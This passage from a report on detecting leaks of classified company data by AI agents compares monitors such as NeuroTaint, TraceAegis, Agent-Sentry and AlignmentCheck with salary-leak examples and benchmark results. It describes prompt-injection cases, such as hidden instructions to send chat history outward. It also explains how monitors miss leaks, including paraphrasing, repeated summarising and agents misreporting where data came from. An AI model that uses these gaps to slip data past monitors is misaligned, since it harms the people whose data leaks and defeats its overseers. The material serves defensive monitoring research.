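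The software probably does something else, since one of the paper's examples refers to "contiguous" overlap. If it measures the longest unbroken run of shared characters, the meeting time and the salary line share at most two characters in a row, for an overlap of 0.13. The post in variant B then passes, but so does "comes in at a little over eighty thousand" in variant A, which also shares at most two characters in a row with the salary line. This measure would be good at finding a copied email address or a quoted sentence, but not a paraphrase.

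### Similar meaning

To find paraphrases, NeuroTaint uses an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If e(x) is the list for text x, the similarity of a source and a sent text is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity = e(source) · e(sent) / (‖e(source)‖ ‖e(sent)‖)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The alarm threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 if the source text came from a search of stored documents or memory. In one of the paper's examples, an instruction to forward every email to an address becomes a recommendation to copy in an archiving service. This check detects the rewording because the meanings are close, even though the two share too little unbroken text to trigger the previous check.

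Comparing a short message with a long document dilutes the similarity, because most of the document is about other things. NeuroTaint therefore also splits the source into fragments of a few sentences and takes the best match:

fragment score = max over all fragments f of [e(f) · e(sent) / (‖e(f)‖ ‖e(sent)‖)]

This gives variant A its best chance of detection so far, because the monitor can compare the post with the line about the analyst instead of the whole salary file. But the check also requires "coverage" of at least 0.10, a term the paper doesn't define. If coverage means the share of fragments that match, one matching salary in a file of 50 fragments gives a coverage of 0.02 and raises no alarm. That would be a poor rule for secrets, because many fit on one line.

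Embeddings also don't reliably separate leaks from harmless messages on the same subject. "We will discuss analyst salaries on Thursday" could score high against the salary file even though it reveals nobody's pay. Such a message is a harder negative for an embedding-based detector than variant B.

### Would the agent have made the same call?

A file can influence a call without any of its content appearing in the call. In the earlier example, a salary determines which of two Public documents the agent posts. Neither document contains anything from the salary file, so comparing the text could not reveal the leak.

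For such cases, NeuroTaint copies the agent's history and replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found". It then prompts a language model to compare both versions and judge whether the agent would still make this call with these arguments. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint raises an alarm. The score is the confidence the model reports, which Cai and colleagues warn isn't a calibrated probability.

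The table shows what each check should do in variants A and B, with the salary file as the source. These are predictions from the published rules, not test results.

| Check | Variant A: reworded salary | Variant B: meeting time |
|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | Misses the leak | No alarm |
| Shared text, as an unbroken run | Misses the leak | No alarm |
| Similar meaning, whole file | Probably misses the leak if the file is long | Probably no alarm |
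| Similar meaning, by fragment | May catch the leak | Probably no alarm |
| Same call without the file? | Should catch the leak | Should raise no alarm |

Variant B gets more complicated if the administrator also lists the calendar as a source. "Thursday at ten" comes from the calendar, so NeuroTaint would correctly report a flow of Internal data to a Public channel, but it would have no record that a manager had approved it. To avoid a false alarm, the monitor has to look up the label of each matching source and any approval that covers it.

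That fix creates a new gap when a single post contains both the approved meeting time and the reworded salary. The text checks match the calendar, and NeuroTaint runs the counterfactual check only when they find nothing, so it never tests the salary file. A reviewer will find an approved calendar entry and may dismiss the alarm. A company concerned with classification boundaries should therefore run the counterfactual check on every Restricted source, whatever the text checks find.

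The check can also fail when two sources contain the same fact. If the agent has read the salary in both the salary file and an offer letter, it still has the salary when either one is removed, so the model may predict each time that the agent would have posted anyway. Cai and colleagues report both sources if they jointly cause a call, but their test removes one source at a time. Removing all Restricted sources at once would catch this leak, though it wouldn't identify the file responsible.

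NeuroTaint relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, reruns the agent's next step with a weakened version of any outside content that might be giving the agent instructions, and compares the two proposed calls. The agent still acts on the original text, because the weakened version may have lost details that the task needs. This tests actual behaviour but requires extra model calls while the user waits. *ExpGuard* (2026), which protects agents from corrupted records of past tasks, does its reruns in advance and uses the results to train a risk model, so live decisions need no second run.

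### Influence and permission

Even a perfect counterfactual check can only show whether a source influenced a call, not whether the flow was allowed. In variant C, the payroll transfer can't happen without the salary file, so the check would flag it every time.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem in defences against hijacking. In its example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user may supply Alice's account number, or the agent may have to look it up with a banking tool. The user has authorised the same transfer in both cases.

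The researchers built 24 cases in which only the origin of the needed value changed. They removed the user's request and the outside content in turn to measure how much each supported the agent's action. More support from outside content moved the score towards an attack. When the value came from a legitimate tool instead of the user, the score moved in that direction in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised recipient with an unauthorised one.

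On the same cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the test doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often, but it also gives no evidence that AttriGuard can distinguish them from unauthorised ones. Part of the problem was that 57.5% of unauthorised runs passed automatically before AttriGuard's stricter check, compared with 29.2% of authorised runs.

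These were constructed cases about authorised actions, not classification labels. A boundary monitor should still measure influence first, because data that didn't influence a message can't leak through it. The monitor then needs the data's label, the destination's clearance and any approval or contract to decide whether to raise an alarm.

### Data that returns from memory

To compare texts, the monitor needs the original source. If an agent copies a salary from a file into a note on Monday and another session posts it on Thursday, Thursday's log may contain the note but not the salary file.

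NeuroTaint handles this with a provenance graph, a record of where data came from and where it went. Each node is a tool call with its arguments, its session and the sources attached to its data. Each edge records which source the data came from, which check found the link and with what confidence. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the source labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the note. It saves the whole graph when the session ends. The labels identify sources, not who may see the data, but a monitor could store classification labels the same way.

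In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a confidential forecast that a project will bring in $84.6 million. Three days later, another session retrieves the note and puts the figure in a report. NeuroTaint doesn't raise an alarm when the note is retrieved. Once the agent writes the report, NeuroTaint compares it with the original source. This approach is less prone to label creep than marking every later session Restricted, because opening the note doesn't restrict unrelated messages.

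The graph still depends on finding the link between the file and the note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that records of origin are usually the first thing lost when an agent condenses its memory, because the agent merges many entries with known sources into one summary that doesn't list them.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, propose a way to keep those records. They sign each memory entry cryptographically so that nobody can alter its origin unnoticed, a protection that Cai and colleagues don't describe for NeuroTaint's stored labels. A signature alone proves only that the agent wrote a summary, not what the summary draws on, so MemLineage also estimates how strongly each earlier entry influenced the new one. The new entry inherits the distrust attached to any earlier entry whose influence is above a threshold. With classification labels, the equivalent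 rule would be:

label of new entry = highest label among earlier entries with influence ≥ threshold

Choosing the threshold is difficult because the estimates may weaken each time the agent summarises a summary. In one test, Ouyang and Hou assumed an influence of 0.9 for the first summary and a 30% drop at each step after that:

influence at step K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The first five values are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the label stays on the first four summaries and is dropped from the fifth, even if the fifth still contains the salary. Ouyang and Hou conclude that a system allowing five steps needs a threshold of 0.10 or lower. But a low threshold also gives a summary the labels of files that barely affected it, which brings back label creep. The 30% drop is an assumption, so the right threshold for a real agent may be quite different. MemLineage is also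 designed to stop untrusted content from triggering sensitive actions, and Ouyang and Hou didn't test it on confidential data.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Content from a source is meant to reach or influence a sink in half of the scenarios but not in the other half. GPT-4.1 mini ran each scenario five times, and a detector counted as flagging a scenario if it flagged at least three of the five runs.

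They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES, the label-tracking system from the previous section. The baseline treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence that data has flowed. F1 combines precision and recall into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 92.1% | 93.5% | 0.928 |
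| FIDES-style baseline | 50.5% | 54.0% | 0.522 |

The baseline is weaker than it looks, because flagging all 400 scenarios would give a higher F1 of 0.667, with 50% precision and 100% recall. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Excluding those four frameworks would raise its F1 to only 0.578.

The FIDES baseline's results also varied strangely between frameworks. It flagged eight of the ten harmless scenarios in 12 frameworks and none in six. The researchers adapted one set of scenario templates to all 20 frameworks, so a rule based on paths should behave much the same in each. The difference may come from how the baseline was connected to the frameworks. The baseline also found only 5 of 30 flows between sessions or agents, whereas the algorithm Costa and colleagues describe gives anything a tool writes the label of its inputs.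 The comparison is therefore with one version of FIDES rather than with the best form of label tracking.

NeuroTaint's recall was high for every kind of evidence.

| Evidence needed to find the flow | Found by NeuroTaint | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Shared text | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| Similar meaning | 75 of 85 | 88.2% |
| Fragments | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Counterfactual question | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |

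Seven of its 13 misses occurred when the agent paraphrased the content several times. This result is the most relevant to variant A, since a salary can also pass through several summaries before it reaches a channel.

Recall on TaintBench depends on the agent model as well as the detector, because the labels describe what a scenario was designed to do, not what happened in a particular run. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stop some attacks before any content reaches the sink. A detector that correctly raises no alarm in those runs is still scored as having missed an attack.

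### Where the false alarms came from

NeuroTaint flagged 16 of the 200 harmless scenarios, a false-positive rate of 8%. The baseline flagged 106, or 53%.

| Harmless scenario | Number | NeuroTaint alarms | Baseline alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and sink both used, but no content flows | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Sent text is on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Model could have written the text from general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |
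| Clean scenario | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint was very good at ignoring sources unrelated to the sent text, as in variant B, but it raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and the sent text were merely on the same topic. It flagged only 2 of the other 186 harmless scenarios, or about 1%.

The overall false-positive rate therefore depends on how often an agent writes about the same subject as its restricted files. On TaintBench this happens in 7% of harmless scenarios. It could be far more common in a personnel department, where an assistant may read salary files and write about pay all day. If it happened in 30% of harmless sessions and the other rates stayed the same, the false-positive rate would be about 31%. Fourteen scenarios adapted from shared templates aren't enough to establish whether every such message raises an alarm, but because of them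 I doubt the 8% rate would hold in such an office.

The choice of similarity thresholds may also have made the rate look better than it is. The paper uses 0.95 for "safe-control policies" and 0.60 for ordinary comparisons, without explaining the difference. If the stricter threshold applied to scenarios already known to be harmless, the result relied on information that wouldn't be available when a company runs the detector.

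The same team built NeuroTaint and TaintBench, and two of its members reviewed the labels. The team fixed the labels before comparing the detectors, which rules out adjusting them afterwards to suit NeuroTaint, but it could still have designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. On two established benchmarks from other teams, NeuroTaint and the baseline had almost identical scores. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions instead of data flows, so they neither confirm nor contradict the TaintBench result.

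### What exact matching misses

MCPHunt's detector matches only exact strings. To estimate how much this misses, Li and colleagues randomly sampled 150 traces from 698 in which an agent had read sensitive data and the detector had found nothing. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the list of fake credentials and had it read everything the agent had sent out in the sampled traces.

The model flagged 12 of the 150 traces, or 8.0% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 13.5%). None contained a complete credential. Four contained part of one, and the other eight only named a type of secret or its location, as in a report that mentions which file holds the database password. Whether such a mention crosses a boundary depends on how the information about the file is labeled.

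If the 8.0% rate held across all 698 traces, about 56 would contain some disclosure, including about 19 with part of a credential. The detector had already flagged 642 traces across the five models, so the count would rise by about 3% if only partial credentials were added, or 9% if everything the judging model flagged were added. These figures are rough because the confidence interval is wide and only one model did the judging. Li and colleagues also say that 8.0% is not a false-negative rate.

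Exact matching seems to undercount leaked credentials only slightly, but it would probably miss many more leaks of salaries or business plans. A password is useless unless it is copied exactly, so agents have a reason to keep it intact, whereas a salary is still useful to a reader when reworded as "a little over eighty thousand".

Exact matching can also run while the agent works, which is an advantage. In their pilot on tasks that copy from web pages, Li and colleagues compared 39 pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs with and without a guard that checked each write for known credentials. The share of runs with a leak fell from 79.5% to 51.3%, and the share of completed tasks stayed about the same. A larger but less controlled comparison suggests one reason so many leaks remained. Some credentials had arrived through a web-request tool that the guard didn't treat as a source, so it couldn't check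 later writes for them. Li and colleagues also withdrew their paper's earlier claim that the guard had eliminated unsafe writes for four of five models, because they could find no data to support it.

### What the checks cost

NeuroTaint's audit takes an average of 0.25 seconds per "execution unit", a term Cai and colleagues don't define. The only language model the text checks need is the small embedding model. NeuroTaint needs one counterfactual question for every source that might have influenced a call, and each question uses 457 tokens on average.

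Checks on real sessions would probably use more tokens. The question contains two versions of the agent's history, so TaintBench's histories must be very short or heavily abbreviated to fit in 457 tokens. MCPHunt's sessions used about 63,200 tokens over 12 turns, or roughly 5,200 per turn. Two full copies of a 5,200-token history would take over 10,000 tokens. Testing three sources for one outgoing message would then take more than 30,000, about half the tokens used by the whole session.

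A company could reduce this by asking the question only when the source is Restricted and the destination has lower clearance. In the personnel example, that leaves one question, about the salary file and the post to the contractors. The audit runs after the session, so it doesn't delay the agent, but it can't stop the post.

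## Learned detectors and language-model reviewers

The monitors described so far all use rules and comparisons that someone has to design. A detector can instead learn from past traces what an agent's sessions usually look like and flag sessions that differ. A language model can also serve as a reviewer that reads the user's request and the agent's actions and judges whether the actions serve the request. Researchers have tested both methods mainly on hijacked agents, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well they detect data crossing classification boundaries.

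### From trace to alarm

Software turns each trace into a list of numbers, called features. A trained model combines these features into a score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use ten features that describe a session without naming its tools. They include the number of calls, the number of different tools, the share of calls with a word such as "send" or "delete" in the tool's name, and the average length of the results. One simple model, logistic regression, multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the products to a constant b, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

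score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀))

Training adjusts the weights so that known attacks score high and harmless sessions score low. Abbasi and colleagues then set the threshold so that it flags 80% of the attacks in the training data. If ten training attacks score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 flags the eight that score 0.5 or higher. The share of attacks it flags in new sessions may be higher or lower, and the method sets no limit on the number of false alarms.

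In the personnel example, variant A (the leaked salary) and variant B (the approved meeting time) both have four calls to four tools, including one write call, and their other features are also the same. Any model that uses only these ten features gives both sessions the same score. To separate them, the features have to cover what the agent read and wrote.

If a company trained a detector on its own past sessions without first removing leaks like those in the MCPHunt tests, the detector would learn to treat such leaks as normal. It might also flag transfers that are unusual but allowed, such as the first payroll transfer to a new firm.

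Some of the information a detector needs isn't in the trace. *DriftNet* (2026) pairs each session with the user's contact list, because whether forwarding a document is routine or theft may depend on whether the recipient is a known contact. Like the recipient lists described earlier, the contact list would also need to include each contact's clearance.

Other detectors model the order of calls. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) mentions ChainWatch, which applies a hidden Markov model to MCP calls. The model represents a session as moving through six attack stages, which cannot be observed directly, and estimates the current stage from the calls.

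### Behaviour rules from past runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns rules from normal sessions. It needs only each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, all of which a gateway can record.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. In normal sessions it looks up the symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, and then consults one or more departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopedics and psychiatry, in either order. TraceAegis therefore puts these two departments on the same level and splits the session into two units:

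- keywords → analysis → orthopedics
- keywords → analysis → psychiatry

A language model then writes a rule summarising when each unit occurs. For example, if past patients with knee pain and those with arm pain went to orthopedics, the rule lists both symptoms as conditions for that department.

TraceAegis checks a new session in two steps. It first flags the session if it contains a unit that has never occurred before, for example because the agent consulted a department before looking up the symptoms. If every unit has occurred before, a language model checks their conditions, which should catch an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

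In the personnel example, the relevant unit would be reading the salary file and then posting to the contractor channel. If no past session had done this, TraceAegis would flag both variant A and variant B. If many had, and their posts contained only meeting times, the learned condition might let B through and flag A. That would be correct, but the result would depend on what past posts contained rather than on what the channel's members are allowed to see.

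Liu and colleagues tested the system on the hospital agent and on one that handles a company's purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions. The abnormal sessions followed either an unfamiliar order or a familiar one with details that didn't fit. The paper doesn't give false-positive rates. The approximate rates below assume a test with 300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions per agent, which matches the paper's other figures.

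| Language model used by TraceAegis | Hospital: recall | Hospital: false-positive rate | Purchasing: recall | Purchasing: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3% | 93.3% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 8% | 93.3% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.3% | 36% | 71.3% | 22% |

The learned rules helped most with recall. Without them, DeepSeek-V3 found 77.7% of the abnormal hospital sessions and 75.7% of the abnormal purchasing sessions. But the rules raised its false-positive rate in purchasing from about 4% to 7%. Splitting sessions into units was essential. When Liu and colleagues removed that step, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on a balanced test fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

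The TraceAegis paper also reports a test on a technology company's vulnerability-detection agent while an internal team attacked it. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 sessions in which the team had disturbed the sequence of steps. The paper doesn't report the number of false alarms in this test, the figure a company would most want from a production system.

All three agents repeat much the same workflow. An office assistant that takes any request will often make harmless calls in a new order, so I expect a detector to raise more false alarms on it.

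### Where each argument came from

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, look at the origin of each value in a tool call. The agent has to report whether a value came from the user's request or an earlier tool result, and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The system separates tools that return data under the company's control, such as a contact list, from tools that return outsiders' text, such as incoming email. It then checks each call that would change something or send something out:

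1. A trained model uses 17 features to estimate the probability that the call is malicious. The features include the order of earlier calls and the share of arguments that came from outsiders' text. Below 0.33 the call goes ahead, and at 0.66 or above the system blocks it.
2. For calls in between, the system looks up values such as recipients and account numbers in an allowlist from past harmless sessions. The call goes ahead if the values are on the list or have a trusted source that the system can verify.
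3. A language model judges the remaining calls. It reads the user's request, the proposed call, the origins of its arguments, a few earlier calls, and excerpts from any outsiders' text that supplied a value.

The third step handles requests like "pay the bill from bills.txt". The account number is new and comes from a file an outsider may have written, so the first two steps can't determine whether to allow the payment. The judge can allow it because the user asked to pay the bill.

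The researchers built 5,380 sessions with seven agents and tested the system on sessions they held out of training. It allowed 96.4% of harmless sessions and blocked 96.8% of successful attacks. False-positive rates ranged from 0.6% for the office agent to 8.2% for the GitHub agent, whose harmless actions often use text from outsiders. The language model had to judge 3.1% of decisions overall and 15.0% for the shopping agent. Each judgement took about 1.2 seconds.

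The false-positive rate rose sharply on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks from other teams. The next table also includes a version that replaces the trained model with hand-written checks, which are combined according to patterns in past sessions.

| Version | Harmless sessions allowed, own benchmark | Harmless sessions allowed, other benchmarks | Attacks blocked, own benchmark | Attacks blocked, other benchmarks |
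|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 96.4% | 64.4% | 96.8% | 90.9% |
| Combined checks | 89.3% | 79.1% | 95.3% | 95.0% |

The trained model flagged more than a third of harmless sessions on the other benchmarks. Sequeira and colleagues attribute this partly to how the requests are worded. Their own tasks usually state at least one important value, such as the account number, while AgentDojo's require the agent to find everything in a file. The combined checks did better than the trained model on the unfamiliar tasks but worse on the familiar ones.

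The abstract gives more favourable figures for these benchmarks, with 95.1% of harmless sessions allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked. For those figures, the researchers built the rules and the allowlist from the same traces they tested on, to match rival systems whose policies covered every task. On held-out traces, the combined checks allowed 87.1% of harmless sessions.

A more basic problem for classification boundaries is that Sequeira and colleagues label a session harmless if nothing the agent could read contained planted instructions. Variant A meets that definition, so it would enter the training data as an example of good behaviour. The allowlist doesn't cover message text, where the salary is, and the judge receives excerpts only from untrusted sources, which would exclude the company's own salary file.

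The record of origins could still be useful if each source also had a classification label, because a monitor could then work out a label for each argument instead of one for the whole session. In variant B, the post would be labeled Internal because it came from the calendar. But the agent supplies the origins itself. If it reported the salary sentence in variant A as text it had generated, with no source, the sentence would lose its Restricted label. Sequeira and colleagues check reported origins against the source text where they can, but acknowledge that this only reduces the problem.

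### Session graphs

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested how much reading the content of calls improves a detector. He represented each session as a graph with one node per call. The graph links each call to the next, and also links two calls if text from the start of one call's result appears in the other's arguments.

Each node had either metadata or content features. The metadata features were the tool's name, the length of the result, and a hash of the arguments (a number computed from the text that doesn't reveal its meaning). The content features were embeddings of the arguments and the result. Zavrak trained several models on these features to separate harmless sessions from attacked ones, mostly using RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions on 80 tasks.

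The table gives AUROC for one of his graph models. In the first column, the training and test sessions came from different tasks. In the second, he split the sessions at random, so the same task could appear in both the training and test sets.

| Features | Different tasks | Random division | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 25.8 points |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 10.1 points |

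The attacks mostly changed the contents of arguments and results rather than which tools were called, so metadata gave little sign of them. The random split hid this weakness because each task uses its own set of tools. A model can memorise which tools went with attacks in training and do well on the same tasks but poorly on new ones. A company that tests a detector on more sessions of the tasks it was trained on could likewise overestimate how well it works on new tasks.

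The graph added little. A network that ignored the links reached an AUROC of 0.896 with content features, and the best graph model reached 0.917. A set of decision trees using averages and maximums of the same embeddings outperformed both, with an AUROC of 0.975, a recall of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. On ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784, and false-positive rates for the models without graphs ranged from 21% to 31%.

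All the attacks in RAS-Eval used one agent model, while the harmless sessions used eight, so the content features may reflect that model's writing style as well as the attacks. Zavrak had too few harmless sessions from that model to rule this out.

This detector would probably struggle with variant A. One of Zavrak's trained graph models detected 36.8% of the 57 test attacks that changed only the arguments, compared with 86.9% of those that changed both arguments and results. The leaked salary is similar because variants A and B differ only in the text of one argument. The embeddings also cover only the first 512 characters of each text, so they would leave out a salary further down the file.

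### Judging actions against the request

AlignmentCheck is a reviewer that needs no training on past sessions. It is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source defences that Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) developed at Meta. A language model receives the user's request, the agent's actions so far and a few worked examples, and checks whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. If it does, AlignmentCheck can stop the agent.

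In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to plan a beach holiday. A travel site contains hidden instructions to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address. Summarising the chat has nothing to do with planning the holiday, so AlignmentCheck should stop the agent before it sends anything. The reviewer only needs to detect that the agent has left its task, even if it doesn't recognise the hidden instructions.

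On Meta's own test of hijacked agents, AlignmentCheck detected over 80% of the attacks with a false-positive rate below 4%. On recorded AgentDojo runs, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 2.9%. It also reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, because the researchers counted a successful harmless run as a failure if AlignmentCheck flagged it. It therefore flagged about one in ten successful harmless runs. Chennabasappa and colleagues also report that AlignmentCheck is much slower than their small classifier for planted instructions.

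Meta's documentation page for *AlignmentCheck* lists the risks it covers as planted instructions, hijacked goals and malicious code. It doesn't list checking whether a reader is cleared for the data, and the two kinds of check can give opposite results. If a user tells the assistant to post the analyst's salary to the contractors, the post does exactly what the user asked, so AlignmentCheck should find nothing wrong, even though the data would cross a classification boundary.

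In variant A, the user asked for a project update and the assistant posted one. The reviewer might flag the sentence about pay, or it might accept staffing costs as a normal part of an update. It might also flag the earlier step where the assistant opens the salary file, because the update doesn't need that file. Stopping the assistant there would prevent the leak, but it would also stop variant B, where the assistant opens the same file. The reviewer should pass the payroll transfer in variant C because the user asked for payroll, but it would also pass the transfer if the contract had expired.

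A reviewer's judgment of the task's purpose is still useful for deciding whether the task needed the salary, because labels alone can't show that.

### How Abbasi and colleagues tested the detectors

The evaluations so far used different attacks, agents and measures, so their results aren't comparable. Abbasi and colleagues tested several detectors on the same sessions and changed the tools, tasks and benchmark to find out when the detectors fail. They also examined eleven earlier evaluations, six of which included no test on data from a second benchmark or source.

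They used two benchmarks:

- AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. Of these, 5,536 are hijacked, 4,000 are ordinary harmless sessions, 1,500 are hard negatives and 1,500 are failed attacks. Its 103 tools are divided among the five areas, with no tool in more than one.
- AgentDojo supplied recorded runs of five agent models. After removing runs with fewer than two tool calls, the researchers had 2,294 successful attacks, 392 harmless runs and 4,987 failed attacks.

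The researchers trained five detectors. The behaviour model uses the ten features described earlier, and the combined model adds a count of how often the agent called each tool. The sequence model takes the tools in order as input, along with the same ten features. The embedding model uses each call's arguments and result. The word model scores a session by the words and word pairs in its text. The researchers also ran AlignmentCheck's published prompt on two language models without training them.

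Tool coverage is the share of calls in the test data whose tool also appeared in the training data:

tool coverage = test calls that use a known tool / all test calls

If a company replaces its chat system after training a detector, three of the four calls in the personnel session use tools seen in training, a coverage of 75%.

| Test | Training data | Test data | Tool coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
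| Standard | AgentDrift | Other AgentDrift sessions | 100% |
| New tasks | AgentDrift | 35 other AgentDrift tasks | 100% |
| New area of work | Four AgentDrift areas | The fifth area | 0% |
| New benchmark | AgentDrift | AgentDojo | 7.5% |
| Control | AgentDojo | Other AgentDojo tasks | 97.6% |

### Unfamiliar tools

New tasks made no clear difference as long as the tools stayed the same, but unfamiliar tools did make a difference. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of tools in the standard test data and changed nothing else.

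| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The sequence model was the best of these three detectors when it covered all the tools and the worst when it covered none. The rankings crossed at about 50% coverage, so a company's best detector can become its worst before the company has replaced all its tools.

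The sequence model represents every unknown tool by the same placeholder. No training session contained an unknown tool, so the model never learned how to interpret the placeholder, which tended to push harmless sessions towards an alarm. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training largely fixed this. The improved model's AUROC fell only to 0.794 when every tool was unknown, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

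Leaving out a whole area of work had a similar effect, with the sequence model's AUROC between 0.639 and 0.736. AgentDrift exaggerates the problem, since most companies' departments share at least some tools. In AgentDojo, the behaviour model didn't consistently overtake the combined model when areas were left out one at a time.

Even a detector without such a placeholder can need a new threshold. The embedding model ranked sessions well in every new area, with AUROC between 0.904 and 0.959. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6–10.6% in medical, coding and web work, and its recall fell to 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email. A company should therefore check the threshold on its own sessions before relying on the alarms.

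### A new benchmark

The next table compares AUROC on AgentDrift with AUROC on AgentDojo. For AlignmentCheck, the first two columns come from the same untrained prompt.

| Detector | AgentDrift, standard test | AgentDojo, after training on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
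| Embedding model | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word model | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.930 | Not trained |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.934 | Not trained |

All five trained detectors did no better than chance on the new benchmark. The same designs did much better after training on AgentDojo (last column), so the attacks in AgentDojo aren't especially hard to detect.

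The word model's near-perfect scores depended on how each benchmark's text was produced. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appeared in 74.2% of ordinary harmless sessions but only 4.6% of hijacked ones, an unintended result of the templates. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the planted instructions appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no harmless run. A detector can score very well by finding such text without learning anything about how a hijacked agent behaves. Signals that an attacker can influence are also generally weak evidence.

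AlignmentCheck continued to perform well, perhaps because it judges whether an action serves the request and never reads the tools' results. Abbasi and colleagues caution that their design can't confirm this. Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so its score of 0.930 may be somewhat optimistic. AlignmentCheck also depends on meaningful tool names, since hiding them lowered its AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765 with Llama.

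A good ranking does not determine how many sessions the reviewer flags. The next table uses AlignmentCheck's decision rule, which flags a session if the language model flags any step.

| Language model | Benchmark | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |
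| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |

Claude had a lower false-positive rate than Llama on AgentDojo but a higher one on AgentDrift. A Llama model generated AgentDrift, which may have helped Llama there. The AgentDrift rates also include hard negatives, which make up 27% of its harmless test sessions. When real attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even at the lower rates.

Claude refused to review some AgentDojo steps, and the decision rule counts an unreadable answer as an objection. Without the 174 refusals, Claude's false-positive rate would have been 2.8%. Llama also flagged 21.2% of failed attacks, and Claude flagged 6.3%. Whether those alarms are false depends on the purpose of the monitoring, because the agent did nothing for the attacker but a security team may still want to know about the attempt.

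### Hijacks and boundary crossings

None of these benchmarks labels boundary crossings. AgentDojo counts a run as compromised if the attacker's goal was reached. It also counts as compromised 101 runs in which the attack aimed only to stop the agent from finishing the user's task, which can succeed without moving any data. A run with no planted instructions counts as harmless even if the agent tells a colleague something that colleague shouldn't know. An AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo therefore doesn't measure how well AlignmentCheck would detect variant A.

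The MCPHunt traces would be a closer test, although they lack a clearance for each destination. None of the studies above used them.

At least one company, Bedrock Data, sells a reviewer that is meant to use classification labels. According to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, the product infers the purpose of the user's task and judges the agent's actions against that purpose and company policies, which refer to the same classifications the product uses for stored data. It reviews each action in light of earlier ones, then the whole session, and can alert staff, mask sensitive data or block the action. This is closer to what a boundary monitor needs than AlignmentCheck is, but the article repeats the vendor's claims and gives no error rates.

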